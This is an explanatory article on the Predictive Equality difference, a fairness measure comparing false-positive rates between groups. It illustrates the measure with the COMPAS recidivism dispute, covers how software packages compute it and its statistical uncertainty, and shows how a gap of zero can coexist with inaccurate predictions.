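# The Predictive Equality difference: comparing false-positive rates between groups, and what the comparison misses

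## Background: wrong flags, groups and the COMPAS dispute

The Predictive Equality difference is a fairness measure for systems that flag people, for instance as likely to commit another crime or to be cheating on a benefit claim. It is the gap between groups in the false-positive rate, the share of people the system flags among those it should not flag. If a fraud detector flags 10% of the honest claimants in one district and 4% in another, the difference is 6 percentage points. A difference of zero means that honest claimants in both districts are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. It does not show how likely that is, or whether the detector catches any fraud.

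Most research on such measures dates from after 2016, when a dispute over a criminal risk score called COMPAS drew wide public attention to the comparison of false-positive rates. The underlying argument is older. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that by the 1970s, scholars of school and job testing had proposed competing definitions of a fair test and found that no test could meet all of them.

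### From score to flag

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, and classifiers that deal with people often do this in two steps. First, a model uses the facts on file about a person to compute a risk score, S, which is higher for higher risk. The operator then picks a decision threshold, t, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the developer labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A court that takes notice of both "medium" and "high" scores in effect sets the threshold at 4, while one that takes notice only of "high" scores sets it at 7. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, usually both correct and wrong ones.

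Statisticians call a flag a positive prediction, whether it helps or harms the person. In a criminal court it harms the defendant, but in lending it can help the applicant. Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, trained a model on German loan records with "positive" meaning a good credit score, so a false positive was a person with bad credit whom the model rated as good. The model made this mistake for 70% of the married or divorced men with bad credit and 55% of the married or divorced women with bad credit. This 15-point gap favoured the men, but in a criminal risk score it would have counted against them.

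### The confusion matrix

Once the outcome is known, each person falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. Y is the truth (1 if the person has the trait, 0 if not), and Ŷ is the system's output.

| | Has the trait (Y = 1) | Lacks the trait (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

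The COMPAS dispute began in May 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an article by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. It opens with one false positive and one false negative. Brisha Borden, who was 18 when she and a friend grabbed a child's bicycle and scooter from outside a house, scored 8. Two years later she had no new charges, which makes her a false positive. Vernon Prater, who had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, scored 3 after shoplifting $86.35 in tools. He later broke into a warehouse and went to prison for eight years, which makes him a false negative. Borden is Black and Prater is white. Establishing a pattern requires error rates rather than two individual cases.

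| Rate | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / everyone | The share of a group that has the trait |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / everyone | The share of a group that the system classifies correctly |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the people who lack the trait, the share the system flags |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the people who have the trait, the share the system flags |
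| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the people the system flags, the share who have the trait |

In probability notation, the FPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0) and the TPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). Both give the chance that a person is flagged, given whether they have the trait. The PPV, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), is the chance that a flagged person has the trait. Some authors use the false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, which is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses.

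The share of flags that are wrong is FP / (TP + FP), or 1 − PPV. This share is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate (FPR), which has the same numerator but a different denominator. The two can differ greatly.

### A worked example

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people. In group A, 400 people have the trait and 600 do not. In group B, 200 have it and 800 do not. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the people with the trait and 10% of the people without it.

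| | A, has the trait | A, lacks the trait | B, has the trait | B, lacks the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 60 | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 540 | 40 | 720 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |

The false-positive rate is 10% in both groups (60/600 in group A and 80/800 in group B), so the Predictive Equality difference is zero. The model still wrongly flags more people in group B, 80 compared with 60, because group B has more people without the trait.

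The flags are also less reliable in group B. In group A the model flags 380 people and is right about 320 of them, a PPV of 84%. In group B it flags 240 and is right about 160, a PPV of 67%. So a third of the flags in group B are wrong, about twice the proportion in group A, even though the model's true-positive and false-positive rates are the same in both groups. The gap comes entirely from the base rates, which are 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Accuracy is slightly higher in group B, at 88% compared with 86% in group A.

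### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, built COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. In Broward County, Florida, the scores inform decisions about pretrial release, and judges in several states have seen them at sentencing.

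ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 who were scored at the pretrial stage, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor municipal offences, and treated any score above "low" as a flag. They compared errors among 7,214 people with two years of follow-up, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 white.

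| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True-positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend (44.8%) and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23.5%). The difference is about 21 percentage points, and the Black rate is nearly twice the white one. COMPAS missed white reoffenders more often, giving low scores to 48% of them, compared with 28% of Black reoffenders.

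ProPublica took the comparison from a 2006 paper by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional services, who studied a rival risk score among 532 men in a work-release programme. Whiteacre found that the score wrongly put 42.7% of African Americans in the high-risk class, compared with 27.7% of white men and 25% of Hispanic men.

The disparity in the Broward figures persists under a stricter threshold. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores as flags, the false-positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. The reporters called this a starker disparity, and the ratio did rise from about two to one to three to one, but the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. On the separate COMPAS score for violent crime, the rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

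According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters made an error in building their two-year file that raised the share of reoffenders to 45.1%, when the correct figure is 36.2%. The error distorts the positive predictive values but barely changes the false-positive rates, because those are calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe did not dispute that the false-positive rates differed. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objected that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, and said that the right statistics showed no sign of bias. Northpointe considered the right statistic to be the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. It was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a flag meant much the same thing in either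 group. A judge has some reason to prefer this number, because the judge sees the flag without knowing whether the defendant will reoffend, and the PPV is the chance that the flag is right.

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made a similar case for the scores in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reported that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with a low score were later arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found the same pattern at individual scores. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants reoffended.

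Flores and colleagues also complained that the reporters had forced a yes-or-no reading on a tool that gives probabilities in three bands. The reporters did do this, because a false-positive rate can't be computed without a cut-off. But the finding does not depend on which cut-off is used. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tested the possible cut-offs on the same data and found unequal error rates across the range.

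Northpointe had argued that more Black defendants would naturally land in the higher-risk class because, as a group, they were rearrested more often. ProPublica replied in July 2016 that this was "true, but not the whole story." COMPAS had flagged 59% of Black defendants as higher-risk, while 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants, while 39% did. The reporters asked readers to take the position of a defendant who will not reoffend. For that person, the risk that matters is the false-positive rate, which was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's.

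A weaker part of ProPublica's reply said that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" had been misclassified, which confuses two denominators. COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend. Of the Black defendants it flagged, 37% did not reoffend, compared with 41% of the flagged white defendants, so the flags were wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* contains a second mistake. The likelihood ratio, which is the TPR divided by the FPR, was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. From this the reporters concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Their own table shows the opposite, since 59% of white defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. A higher score did raise the odds of reoffending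 by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

Neither slip affects the main finding. The gap in false-positive rates and the near-equality of the positive predictive values can both be computed from the same eight counts, and each side was right about its own number. They disagreed about which number fairness depends on. They could not have settled this by requiring equal positive predictive values along with equal false-positive and false-negative rates, because Chouldechova showed that an instrument cannot meet all three requirements when base rates differ.

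### Where the name comes from

The term "predictive equality" comes from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used it for equal false-positive rates across groups. They credited the condition to earlier papers and treated it as one of three popular definitions of fairness. They then used the Broward County data to estimate how much enforcing each definition would reduce public safety. Their version compares detention decisions, and it holds if courts detain the same share of each racial group among defendants who would commit no violent crime if released. ProPublica had compared risk labels, but a judge can release a defendant with a high score or detain one with a low score, so equal false-positive rates for the labels do not guarantee equal false-positive rates for detention.

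Chouldechova's "error rate balance" is stricter than predictive equality because it requires equal false-negative rates as well as equal false-positive rates. Verma and Rubin list the two requirements separately in their catalogue of definitions. They call the one for false positives "false positive error rate balance" and give predictive equality as another name for it.

Predictive parity is a different criterion from predictive equality, despite the similar name. Chouldechova uses the term to mean equal positive predictive values, which was Northpointe's standard. Other authors use it to mean calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the trait equally often in every group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues added a footnote to distinguish predictive equality from predictive parity.

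## How the Predictive Equality difference is defined and calculated

Predictive equality holds between two groups, a and b, when people who lack the trait have the same chance of a flag in both:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

A is the person's group, and each side of the equation is one group's false-positive rate (FPR). Measured rates almost never match exactly, so analysts report how far apart they are in one of three forms.

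| Form | Formula | Value when the rates are equal | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | FPRa − FPRb | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Absolute gap | FPRa − FPRb, without its sign | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Ratio | FPRa / FPRb | 1 | 0 upwards |

The signed gap shows which group the system wrongly flags more often, if the reader knows which rate the analyst subtracted from which. The absolute gap gives only the size of the difference. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) uses the absolute gap, as did the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) in a 2021 contest to forecast reoffending. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explain that NIJ multiplied each entry's accuracy score by 1 minus the absolute gap between Black and white parolees. A gap of 5 percentage points therefore reduced an entry's score by 5%.

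All three forms need only two counts from each group, the false positives and the true negatives. Each form describes the system at a single decision threshold and assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct.

### Difference and ratio

The gap and the ratio can rank two systems in opposite order.

| FPR in group a | FPR in group b | Gap | Ratio | Extra wrong flags per 100,000 people without the trait |
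|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.99 points | 100 | 990 |
| 50% | 40% | 10 points | 1.25 | 10,000 |

The second system's gap is ten times as large, but the first system's ratio is far worse, because its false-positive rate is 100 times as high for group a as for group b. The gap is the better guide to how many more people are wrongly flagged, and the ratio is the better guide to how unevenly the risk falls. When errors are rare, the gap is small even if they fall very unevenly, so the ratio matters most where a single error is very serious, such as a false arrest. The two measures moved in opposite directions when ProPublica applied its stricter threshold to the COMPAS scores.

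The ratio depends heavily on whether the analyst counts errors or correct decisions. Error rates of 1% and 0.01% differ by a factor of 100, but the matching rates of correct decisions, 99% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of only 1.01. The gap is 0.99 percentage points either way. The ratio is also undefined when the group in the denominator has no false positives, which happens easily in small samples.

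Some analysts treat two rates as fair if the lower divided by the higher exceeds 0.8. Rates of 40% and 50% give a ratio of exactly 0.8. This "four-fifths rule" comes from US employment law, where it compares the shares of applicants whom an employer selects from different groups. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, part of the guide to an open-source Python package, warns that the rule has no validity outside that setting.

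### More than two groups or classes

With three or more groups, each pair has its own gap, and the analyst has to reduce these gaps to one number. By default, Fairlearn subtracts the lowest group rate from the highest. Its other option is to take the largest absolute difference between any group's rate and the overall rate.

Suppose the FPR is 12% in group A and 4% in group B, a pairwise gap of 8 points. If 500 people in each group lack the trait, the overall rate is 8% and each group is 4 points from it. If 900 people in group A and 100 in group B lack the trait, the overall rate is 11.2% and group B is 7.2 points from it. The overall rate always lies between the highest and lowest group rates, so the largest distance from it is between half the pairwise gap and the full gap. With a tolerance of 5 points, a system can therefore pass on one measure and fail on the other.

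In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) choose the largest gap in false-positive rates between any two groups. They link this choice to John Rawls's principle that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the worst-off group, but the link is loose because the gap can shrink without that group faring any better.

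When a model has more than two outputs, "false positive" has no single meaning. A hospital model that sorts patients into "urgent", "soon" and "routine", for example, can mistake each class for either of the others. A common workaround is to test one class against all the rest, but this can hide a disparity. Suppose the model rates 30% of the "soon" patients and none of the "routine" patients as urgent in group A, and does the reverse in group B. If each group has equal numbers of "soon" and "routine" patients, the FPR for "urgent" is 15% in both groups and the difference is zero.

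For this reason Grazioso and colleagues list predictive equality as "not generalizable" to many classes. They propose "off-diagonal equality", which requires every group to have the same rate of each specific mistake, P(Ŷ = k | Y = j) for every true class j and every wrong output k. Their measure is the largest gap in any of these rates between any two groups, which is 30 points in the hospital example. This criterion is stricter than predictive equality because, even with two classes, it covers missed cases as well as wrong flags. A system that meets it in full therefore also meets equalised odds.

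### Which outcome counts as positive

The formula does not specify which of the two outcomes is the "trait". If an analyst recodes the data so that the other outcome counts as positive, false positives become false negatives and vice versa, so the same formula gives the share of people with the original trait whom the system misses.

In the COMPAS data, with "will reoffend" as the positive outcome, the false-positive rate for Black defendants minus the rate for white defendants is plus 21 percentage points. With "will not reoffend" as the positive outcome, a false positive is a reoffender with a low score, and the difference becomes minus 20 points. The first figure covers only people who did not reoffend, and the second covers only people who did. Recoding the outcome therefore changes the measure from predictive equality to equal opportunity.

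In *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the choice between those two criteria depends on this coding. A false negative, or wrongful rejection, usually matters more when the positive outcome is a benefit, such as a job, but a false positive matters more when it is a burden, such as dismissal.

Researchers do not follow one convention. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, apply one set of formulas to three standard datasets:

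- In the COMPAS data, label 1 means that the person reoffended, so a false positive counts against the person.
- In the Adult census data, label 1 means an income above $50,000, so a false positive is someone whose income the model overrates. A lender who used the model would treat this person too well.
- In the German credit data, 30% of people have label 1, which matches the share of bad credit risks, so a false positive again counts against the person. Verma and Rubin coded the German records the other way round.

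Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also call the condition on people with label 0 "equal opportunity", though most authors call it predictive equality. The figure they report combines the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates.

The NIJ data have the same problem. The institute counted a forecast of reoffending as positive, but *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) used the same records and counted "no reoffence" as positive. Its "predictive equality" therefore compares how often the models miss Black and white reoffenders. The gap in wrongly flagged non-reoffenders appears under "equal opportunity".

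### What the software computes

For any metric, including the FPR, Fairlearn returns the largest absolute difference between groups. It calculates the ratio by dividing the lowest group rate by the highest, so the ratio never exceeds 1. If the highest rate is 100 times the lowest, the ratio is 0.01.

*Examine Predictive Equality of a Model* documents the function that calculates this metric in the R package fairmetrics. The function accepts exactly two groups and returns their false-positive rates (FPRs), the signed difference between them, their ratio, and 95% confidence intervals for the difference and the ratio. The default threshold is 0.5, and this choice affects the FPRs. The package's own example, which predicts deaths within 28 days among hospital patients, uses 0.41 to bring the overall FPR to about 5%.

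If the interval for the gap includes zero, the function also prints that there is "not enough evidence" against predictive equality, which is more careful than declaring the model fair. But the code in fairmetrics' *R/eval_pred_equality.R* rounds the ends of the interval to two decimals before comparing them with zero. An interval from 0.4 to 3 percentage points (0.004 to 0.03) becomes 0.00 to 0.03, so the function wrongly reports insufficient evidence. This matters most for systems with rare errors, where real gaps are often below one percentage point.

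IBM's *False positive rate difference evaluation metric* calculates the score as the "monitored" group's false-positive rate minus the "reference" group's, so the score can be negative. The page also calls the score a "ratio" of the two rates, but a ratio could not be negative and would be 1 for equal rates, whereas IBM lists 0 as the best score. "Ratio" is probably a slip, because IBM's *False negative rate difference evaluation metric* has "difference" in the same place. The stated range of 0 to 1 is also inconsistent with the page's explanation of values below 0.

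For IBM, a positive value means more false positives in the monitored group. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.false_positive_rate_diff*, the reference page for another Python function, also defines the difference as group a's rate minus group b's, but treats a positive value as bias against group b. That makes sense if a flag is a benefit, such as a job offer, because group a then receives more undeserved offers. For a criminal risk score, where a flag is a harm, a positive value would instead mean bias against group a.

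### Sampling error

A gap computed from data is an estimate, and it would come out differently with another sample of people. Its standard error measures how much it would typically vary. If na and nb are the numbers of people in each group who lack the trait, then

SE = √[ FPRa(1 − FPRa)/na + FPRb(1 − FPRb)/nb ]

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed gap to 1.96 above it.

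In the worked example of the previous section, 600 people in group A and 800 in group B lacked the trait, and both false-positive rates were 10%. The interval around the observed gap of zero has a margin of 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true gap of 3 points in either direction. If only 50 people in group A lacked the trait, the margin would be 8.6 points, and even unlimited data on group B would only reduce it to 8.3. To reduce the margin to 1 point, the analyst would need about 6,900 people without the trait in each group.

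The same formula gives a margin of 3.2 points for the COMPAS gap, so the interval runs from about 18 to 25 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

The formula is unreliable when false positives are very rare. If a sample of 50 people without the trait contains no false positives, the formula gives that group's rate a standard error of zero, as though the rate were known exactly. But a system with a true FPR of 6% would produce no false positives in a sample of that size about one time in twenty.

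Many analysts use the bootstrap instead of a formula. The computer builds a new sample of the same size by drawing people at random from the original, putting each one back before the next draw. It recalculates the gap, repeats this many times, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Fairlearn redraws the whole dataset and takes the ends of the interval directly from the results. The fairmetrics function redraws each group separately, 2,500 times by default, and puts the standard deviation of the results into the usual 1.96 formula. For the ratio, it uses logarithms, which are not finite when a redrawn group contains no false positives.

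Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* cautions that extra redraws make the interval more precise but not more accurate, because the bootstrap cannot correct a sample that misrepresents the population. The interval also leaves out some uncertainty if the analyst redraws only the test data. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, redrew the test data 1,000 times for models they had trained on the NIJ data. Their standard errors reflect chance variation in the test sample, but not how the gap would change if they trained the models on different people.

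Fairlearn also warns against concluding that two rates are equal because their separate intervals overlap. Suppose a system wrongly flags 72 of 600 people in group A (12%) and 64 of 800 in group B (8%). The intervals for the two rates overlap, at 9.4% to 14.6% and 6.1% to 9.9%, but the interval for the gap is 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, which excludes zero. An analyst should compute an interval for the gap. If it includes zero, the sample may just be too small to detect a difference.

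### Why the largest of many gaps is too large

Taking the absolute value introduces an upward bias. If the two groups of 600 and 800 truly have the same 10% rate, some samples will show a positive gap and others a negative one. The signed gaps will average zero, but the absolute gaps cannot cancel out and will average 1.3 points.

The bias grows with the number of groups. If twenty groups each contain 50 people without the trait and have a true FPR of 10%, the largest pairwise gap will average more than 15 points, although the true gap is zero. This happens because the calculation subtracts the lowest observed FPR from the highest, and in this example those rates differ only by chance.

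In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. They tested six common summaries of disparity, including the largest pairwise gap, the ratio and the largest distance from the mean. All six overstated the true disparity, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model treats 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups merely because there are more language groups.

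As a remedy, Lum and colleagues suggest measuring the variance of the groups' rates. The observed variance is, on average, the true variance plus the mean of the squared standard errors, so the analyst can subtract that mean. A bootstrap needs a further correction because resampling adds noise to what was already in the original sample. In simulations with 100 groups for which the model performed equally well, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while intervals with both corrections contained it more than 99% of the time.

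The corrections can change a conclusion: on the Adult census data, the ordinary intervals indicated that a model's true-positive rate varied by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. Fairlearn uses an ordinary bootstrap to calculate its interval for the largest gap, so that interval should be interpreted cautiously when there are many small groups. Dropping those groups would make the estimate more stable but would exclude the people an audit may most need to protect.

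### A significance test on recidivism data

Joshi's study tests whether gaps like these could be due to chance. Joshi trained four models on the NIJ records of people on parole in Georgia, using 250-fold cross-validation. This method splits the data into 250 parts, or folds, trains a model on 249 of them, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats until each fold has served as the test set. Joshi then used a t-test to compare the 250 rates for white people with the 250 rates for Black people. The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, and a value beyond about 2 conventionally counts as significant.

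| Model | Reoffenders missed, white minus Black (Joshi's "predictive equality") | t | Non-reoffenders flagged, Black minus white (Joshi's "equal opportunity") | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −0.1 points | −2 | 4.2 points | 33 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 1.8 points | 30 | 7.1 points | 77 |
| Random forest | 2.9 points | 53 | 8.8 points | 93 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.2 points | 39 | 5.4 points | 64 |

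*The t columns for non-reoffenders omit the minus sign that results from Joshi's order of subtraction.*

The t statistics are too large to be credible. A gap of 2.9 points with a t of 53 implies a standard error of about 0.05 points. Joshi gives the size of the dataset as 250,000, but White and colleagues report 18,028 people for training and 7,807 for testing, and Joshi's tables add up to 25,750. Even if all 25,750 had reoffended, and so counted towards the comparison, and the model had missed a fifth of them, the standard error would be about 0.5 points, ten times the implied figure, and t would be about 6.

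By that calculation, the random forest's gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. The logistic regression's gap of 0.1 points, with a standard error near 0.5, is indistinguishable from zero, although Joshi calls it statistically significant "reverse discrimination".

Cross-validation cannot justify the certainty that Joshi reports. The t-test assumes that the 250 models' results are independent, but any two models share 248 of their 249 training folds, so they are nearly identical. The results therefore show little about how the gap would change with new training data. This shared training data does not fully explain the tiny standard errors, though, because each test fold contains different people. Such a narrow spread looks more like the result of computing the rates on heavily overlapping sets of people.

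Even a sound significance test does not show whether a gap is large enough to matter. With enough data, a gap of 0.1 percentage points becomes significant, while with only 50 people in one group, a gap of 8 points may not. The significant gaps in Joshi's "predictive equality" are 18 to 29 more missed reoffenders per 1,000 among white people than among Black people. The gaps in wrong flags are larger, with 42 to 88 more per 1,000 among Black people who did not reoffend than among white people who did not. Grazioso and colleagues note that practitioners commonly set a tolerance and accept any model whose gap falls below it. The European Union's AI Act does not set that tolerance, since it requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it.

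## How equal false-positive rates can hide inaccurate predictions

A model can have a Predictive Equality difference of zero and still be wrong about most people, for two reasons. First, subtracting one group's false-positive rate (FPR) from another's cancels any error that the groups share. Second, the FPR covers only people who lack the trait, so it doesn't count the people with the trait whom the model misses.

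### Errors that the groups share

The gap in false-positive rates is zero whether a system wrongly flags 1% or 60% of the people without the trait in each group. In the worked example, 600 people in group A and 800 in group B lack the trait, so a 1% rate produces 14 wrong flags and a 60% rate produces 840.

The metric can also hide inaccurate predictions when the gap is not zero. False-positive rates of 61% and 60% differ by 1 point, while rates of 4% and 1% differ by 3 points. The system with the higher rates scores better on the metric, although it wrongly flags 846 people in the example and the other system wrongly flags only 32. Replacing the difference with a ratio does not help, because 1% divided by 1% and 60% divided by 60% both equal 1.

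*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) points out that group criteria require groups to be equal on some property but don't specify what its value should be. For example, a system can flag equal shares of two groups by flagging everybody, nobody or the same share of each in between.

### People whom the system misses

The formula for the FPR includes neither true positives nor false negatives. A developer could change the model to miss every person with the trait in one group without changing that group's FPR. For this reason, *Machine learning fairness notions* describes predictive equality as "completely insensitive to false negatives".

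In the survey's toy hiring data, the model wrongly selects one of the two unsuitable women and one of the two unsuitable men, so the FPR is 50% for both sexes and the gap is zero. But it selects three of the five suitable men and only one of the three suitable women.

A proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues uses the same property. If two rules for detaining defendants have the same overall FPR, they must detain the same number of people who would commit no violent crime if released. If one rule detains more people in total, every additional detainee would have committed a violent crime. That rule therefore prevents more crime without any more wrongful detentions.

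*Machine learning fairness notions* therefore advises against predictive equality for hiring and university admissions. It accepts predictive equality for criminal risk assessment and considers it especially suitable for face recognition in criminal investigations.

This advice addresses missed cases but not false-positive rates that are high in every group. A face recognition system that wrongly matched 60% of innocent people in every ethnic group would have a Predictive Equality difference of zero, even though the survey recommends the criterion for face recognition because of wrong matches.

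### How accuracy depends on both error rates

Accuracy depends on both the FPR and the true-positive rate (TPR). In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the trait and (1 − p)N do not. The system correctly flags a share TPR of those with the trait, so TP = pN × TPR. It correctly leaves alone a share 1 − FPR of those without it, so TN = (1 − p)N × (1 − FPR). Adding the two and dividing by N gives

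accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

In the worked example, the original model's accuracy is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86% in group A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 88% in group B.

Predictive equality requires only that the FPR in this formula be the same for both groups. It does not set the value of the FPR, and it places no condition on the TPR. Even if the FPR is fixed at 10% in both groups, accuracy can vary widely:

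| TPR | Accuracy in group A | Accuracy in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 72% |
| 10% | 58% | 74% |
| 80% | 86% | 88% |
| 100% | 94% | 92% |

Each accuracy range is as wide as the group's base rate, which is 40 points in group A and 20 in group B. Because the TPR can differ between the groups, accuracy in group A could be anywhere from 38 points lower than in group B to 22 points higher, even when their false-positive rates are equal. Ruling out models that do worse than chance hardly narrows the ranges. A model that flags people at random has a TPR equal to its FPR, so the minimum accuracy rises only to 58% in group A and 74% in group B.

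If the FPRs must be equal but can take any value, a model can have any level of accuracy. The gap is zero for a model that is wrong about every person, with an FPR of 100% and a TPR of 0% in both groups, and also for a perfect model, with an FPR of 0% and a TPR of 100% in both groups.

The formula also corrects a claim about equalised odds, the criterion that both the TPR and the FPR are the same in every group. *Machine learning fairness notions* includes a proposition that a model that meets this criterion always has equal accuracy across groups, and Fairlearn similarly says that equalised odds "enforces that the accuracy is equally high across all groups". But if two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the formula gives

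accuracy in A − accuracy in B = (pA − pB) × (TPR + FPR − 1)

When two groups have the same true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), the difference in their accuracy is zero only if their base rates are equal or the TPR equals 1 − FPR. For the original model, the difference is 0.2 × (−0.1), or −2 percentage points (86% versus 88%).

Accuracy can also mislead when the trait is rare, because it barely changes with how many of the people who have the trait the system finds. If 1% of a group has the trait and the FPR is 10%, accuracy is 89.1% when the system misses everyone with the trait and 90.1% when it finds them all. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of a cancer that affects less than 1% of people, for which a program that always predicts "no cancer" is more than 99% accurate. It is therefore better to compare classifiers on false-positive and false-negative rates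 as well as accuracy.

### Six classifiers with a gap of zero

All six classifiers in this table have a Predictive Equality difference of exactly zero on the worked example.

| Classifier | FPR, both groups | TPR in A | TPR in B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 80% | 80% | 86% | 88% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Flag everyone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
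| Flag no one | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversed model | 90% | 20% | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Half-random model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 86% | 74% |

Flagging everyone and flagging no one show the two causes separately. If a system flags everyone, all its errors are wrong flags, but its false-positive rate is 100% in both groups, so subtracting one rate from the other gives zero. A system that flags no one has a false-positive rate of 0% in both groups because all its errors are missed cases, which the rate doesn't count.

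The coin flip is an uninformative classifier, meaning its flags are unrelated to the truth. If a system flags a fixed share of people at random, its FPR and TPR both equal that share on average, whatever the base rates are. The coin's FPR gap between groups is therefore zero on average, but chance would produce some gap in a real test. If one group had 600 people without the trait and the other had 800, the observed gap would be within about 5 percentage points of zero 95% of the time.

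A classifier can be uninformative without looking random. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, describe an imaginary bank that uses a classifier to choose which mortgage applications to examine more closely. A positive prediction means that the applicant will probably repay on time. Of 2,000 younger workers, 200 would repay on time, as would 2,000 of 6,000 more experienced workers.

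At one setting, the classifier selects 30% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. The gap in false-positive rates is therefore zero, but the classifier does no better than picking applicants at random within each group. It selects 600 younger workers, of whom 60 (10%) would repay, the same share as among all younger applicants. It selects 1,800 experienced workers, of whom 600 (a third) would repay, again the same share as in the whole group.

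The reversed model switches every decision the original model makes, so it is wrong wherever the original is right. Each group's false-positive rate becomes 1 minus its old value, which changes the sign of the gap between groups but not its size. A programming error that swapped "flag" and "do not flag" would therefore not change the absolute gap.

The half-random model is more plausible than the others and harder to notice. In group A it performs exactly like the original. In group B its TPR and FPR are both 10%, so it does no better than picking a tenth of the group at random. It flags 100 people in group B, of whom 80 lack the trait, and misses 180 of the 200 who have it. Its accuracy in group B is 74%, lower than the 80% it would achieve by flagging nobody.

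Someone could build such a system deliberately by developing a good model for one group, measuring its FPR, and then flagging that share of the other group at random. Fairlearn quotes a similar case from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in which a company hires carefully from one group and carelessly from another, but at the same rate. That example concerns equal hiring rates, but the textbook adds that similar arguments apply to other statistical criteria. Such a system could also arise by accident if the recorded data predict the trait well in one group and not at all in the other.

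COMPAS had false-positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A coin flip would have eliminated this gap by raising both rates to 50%.

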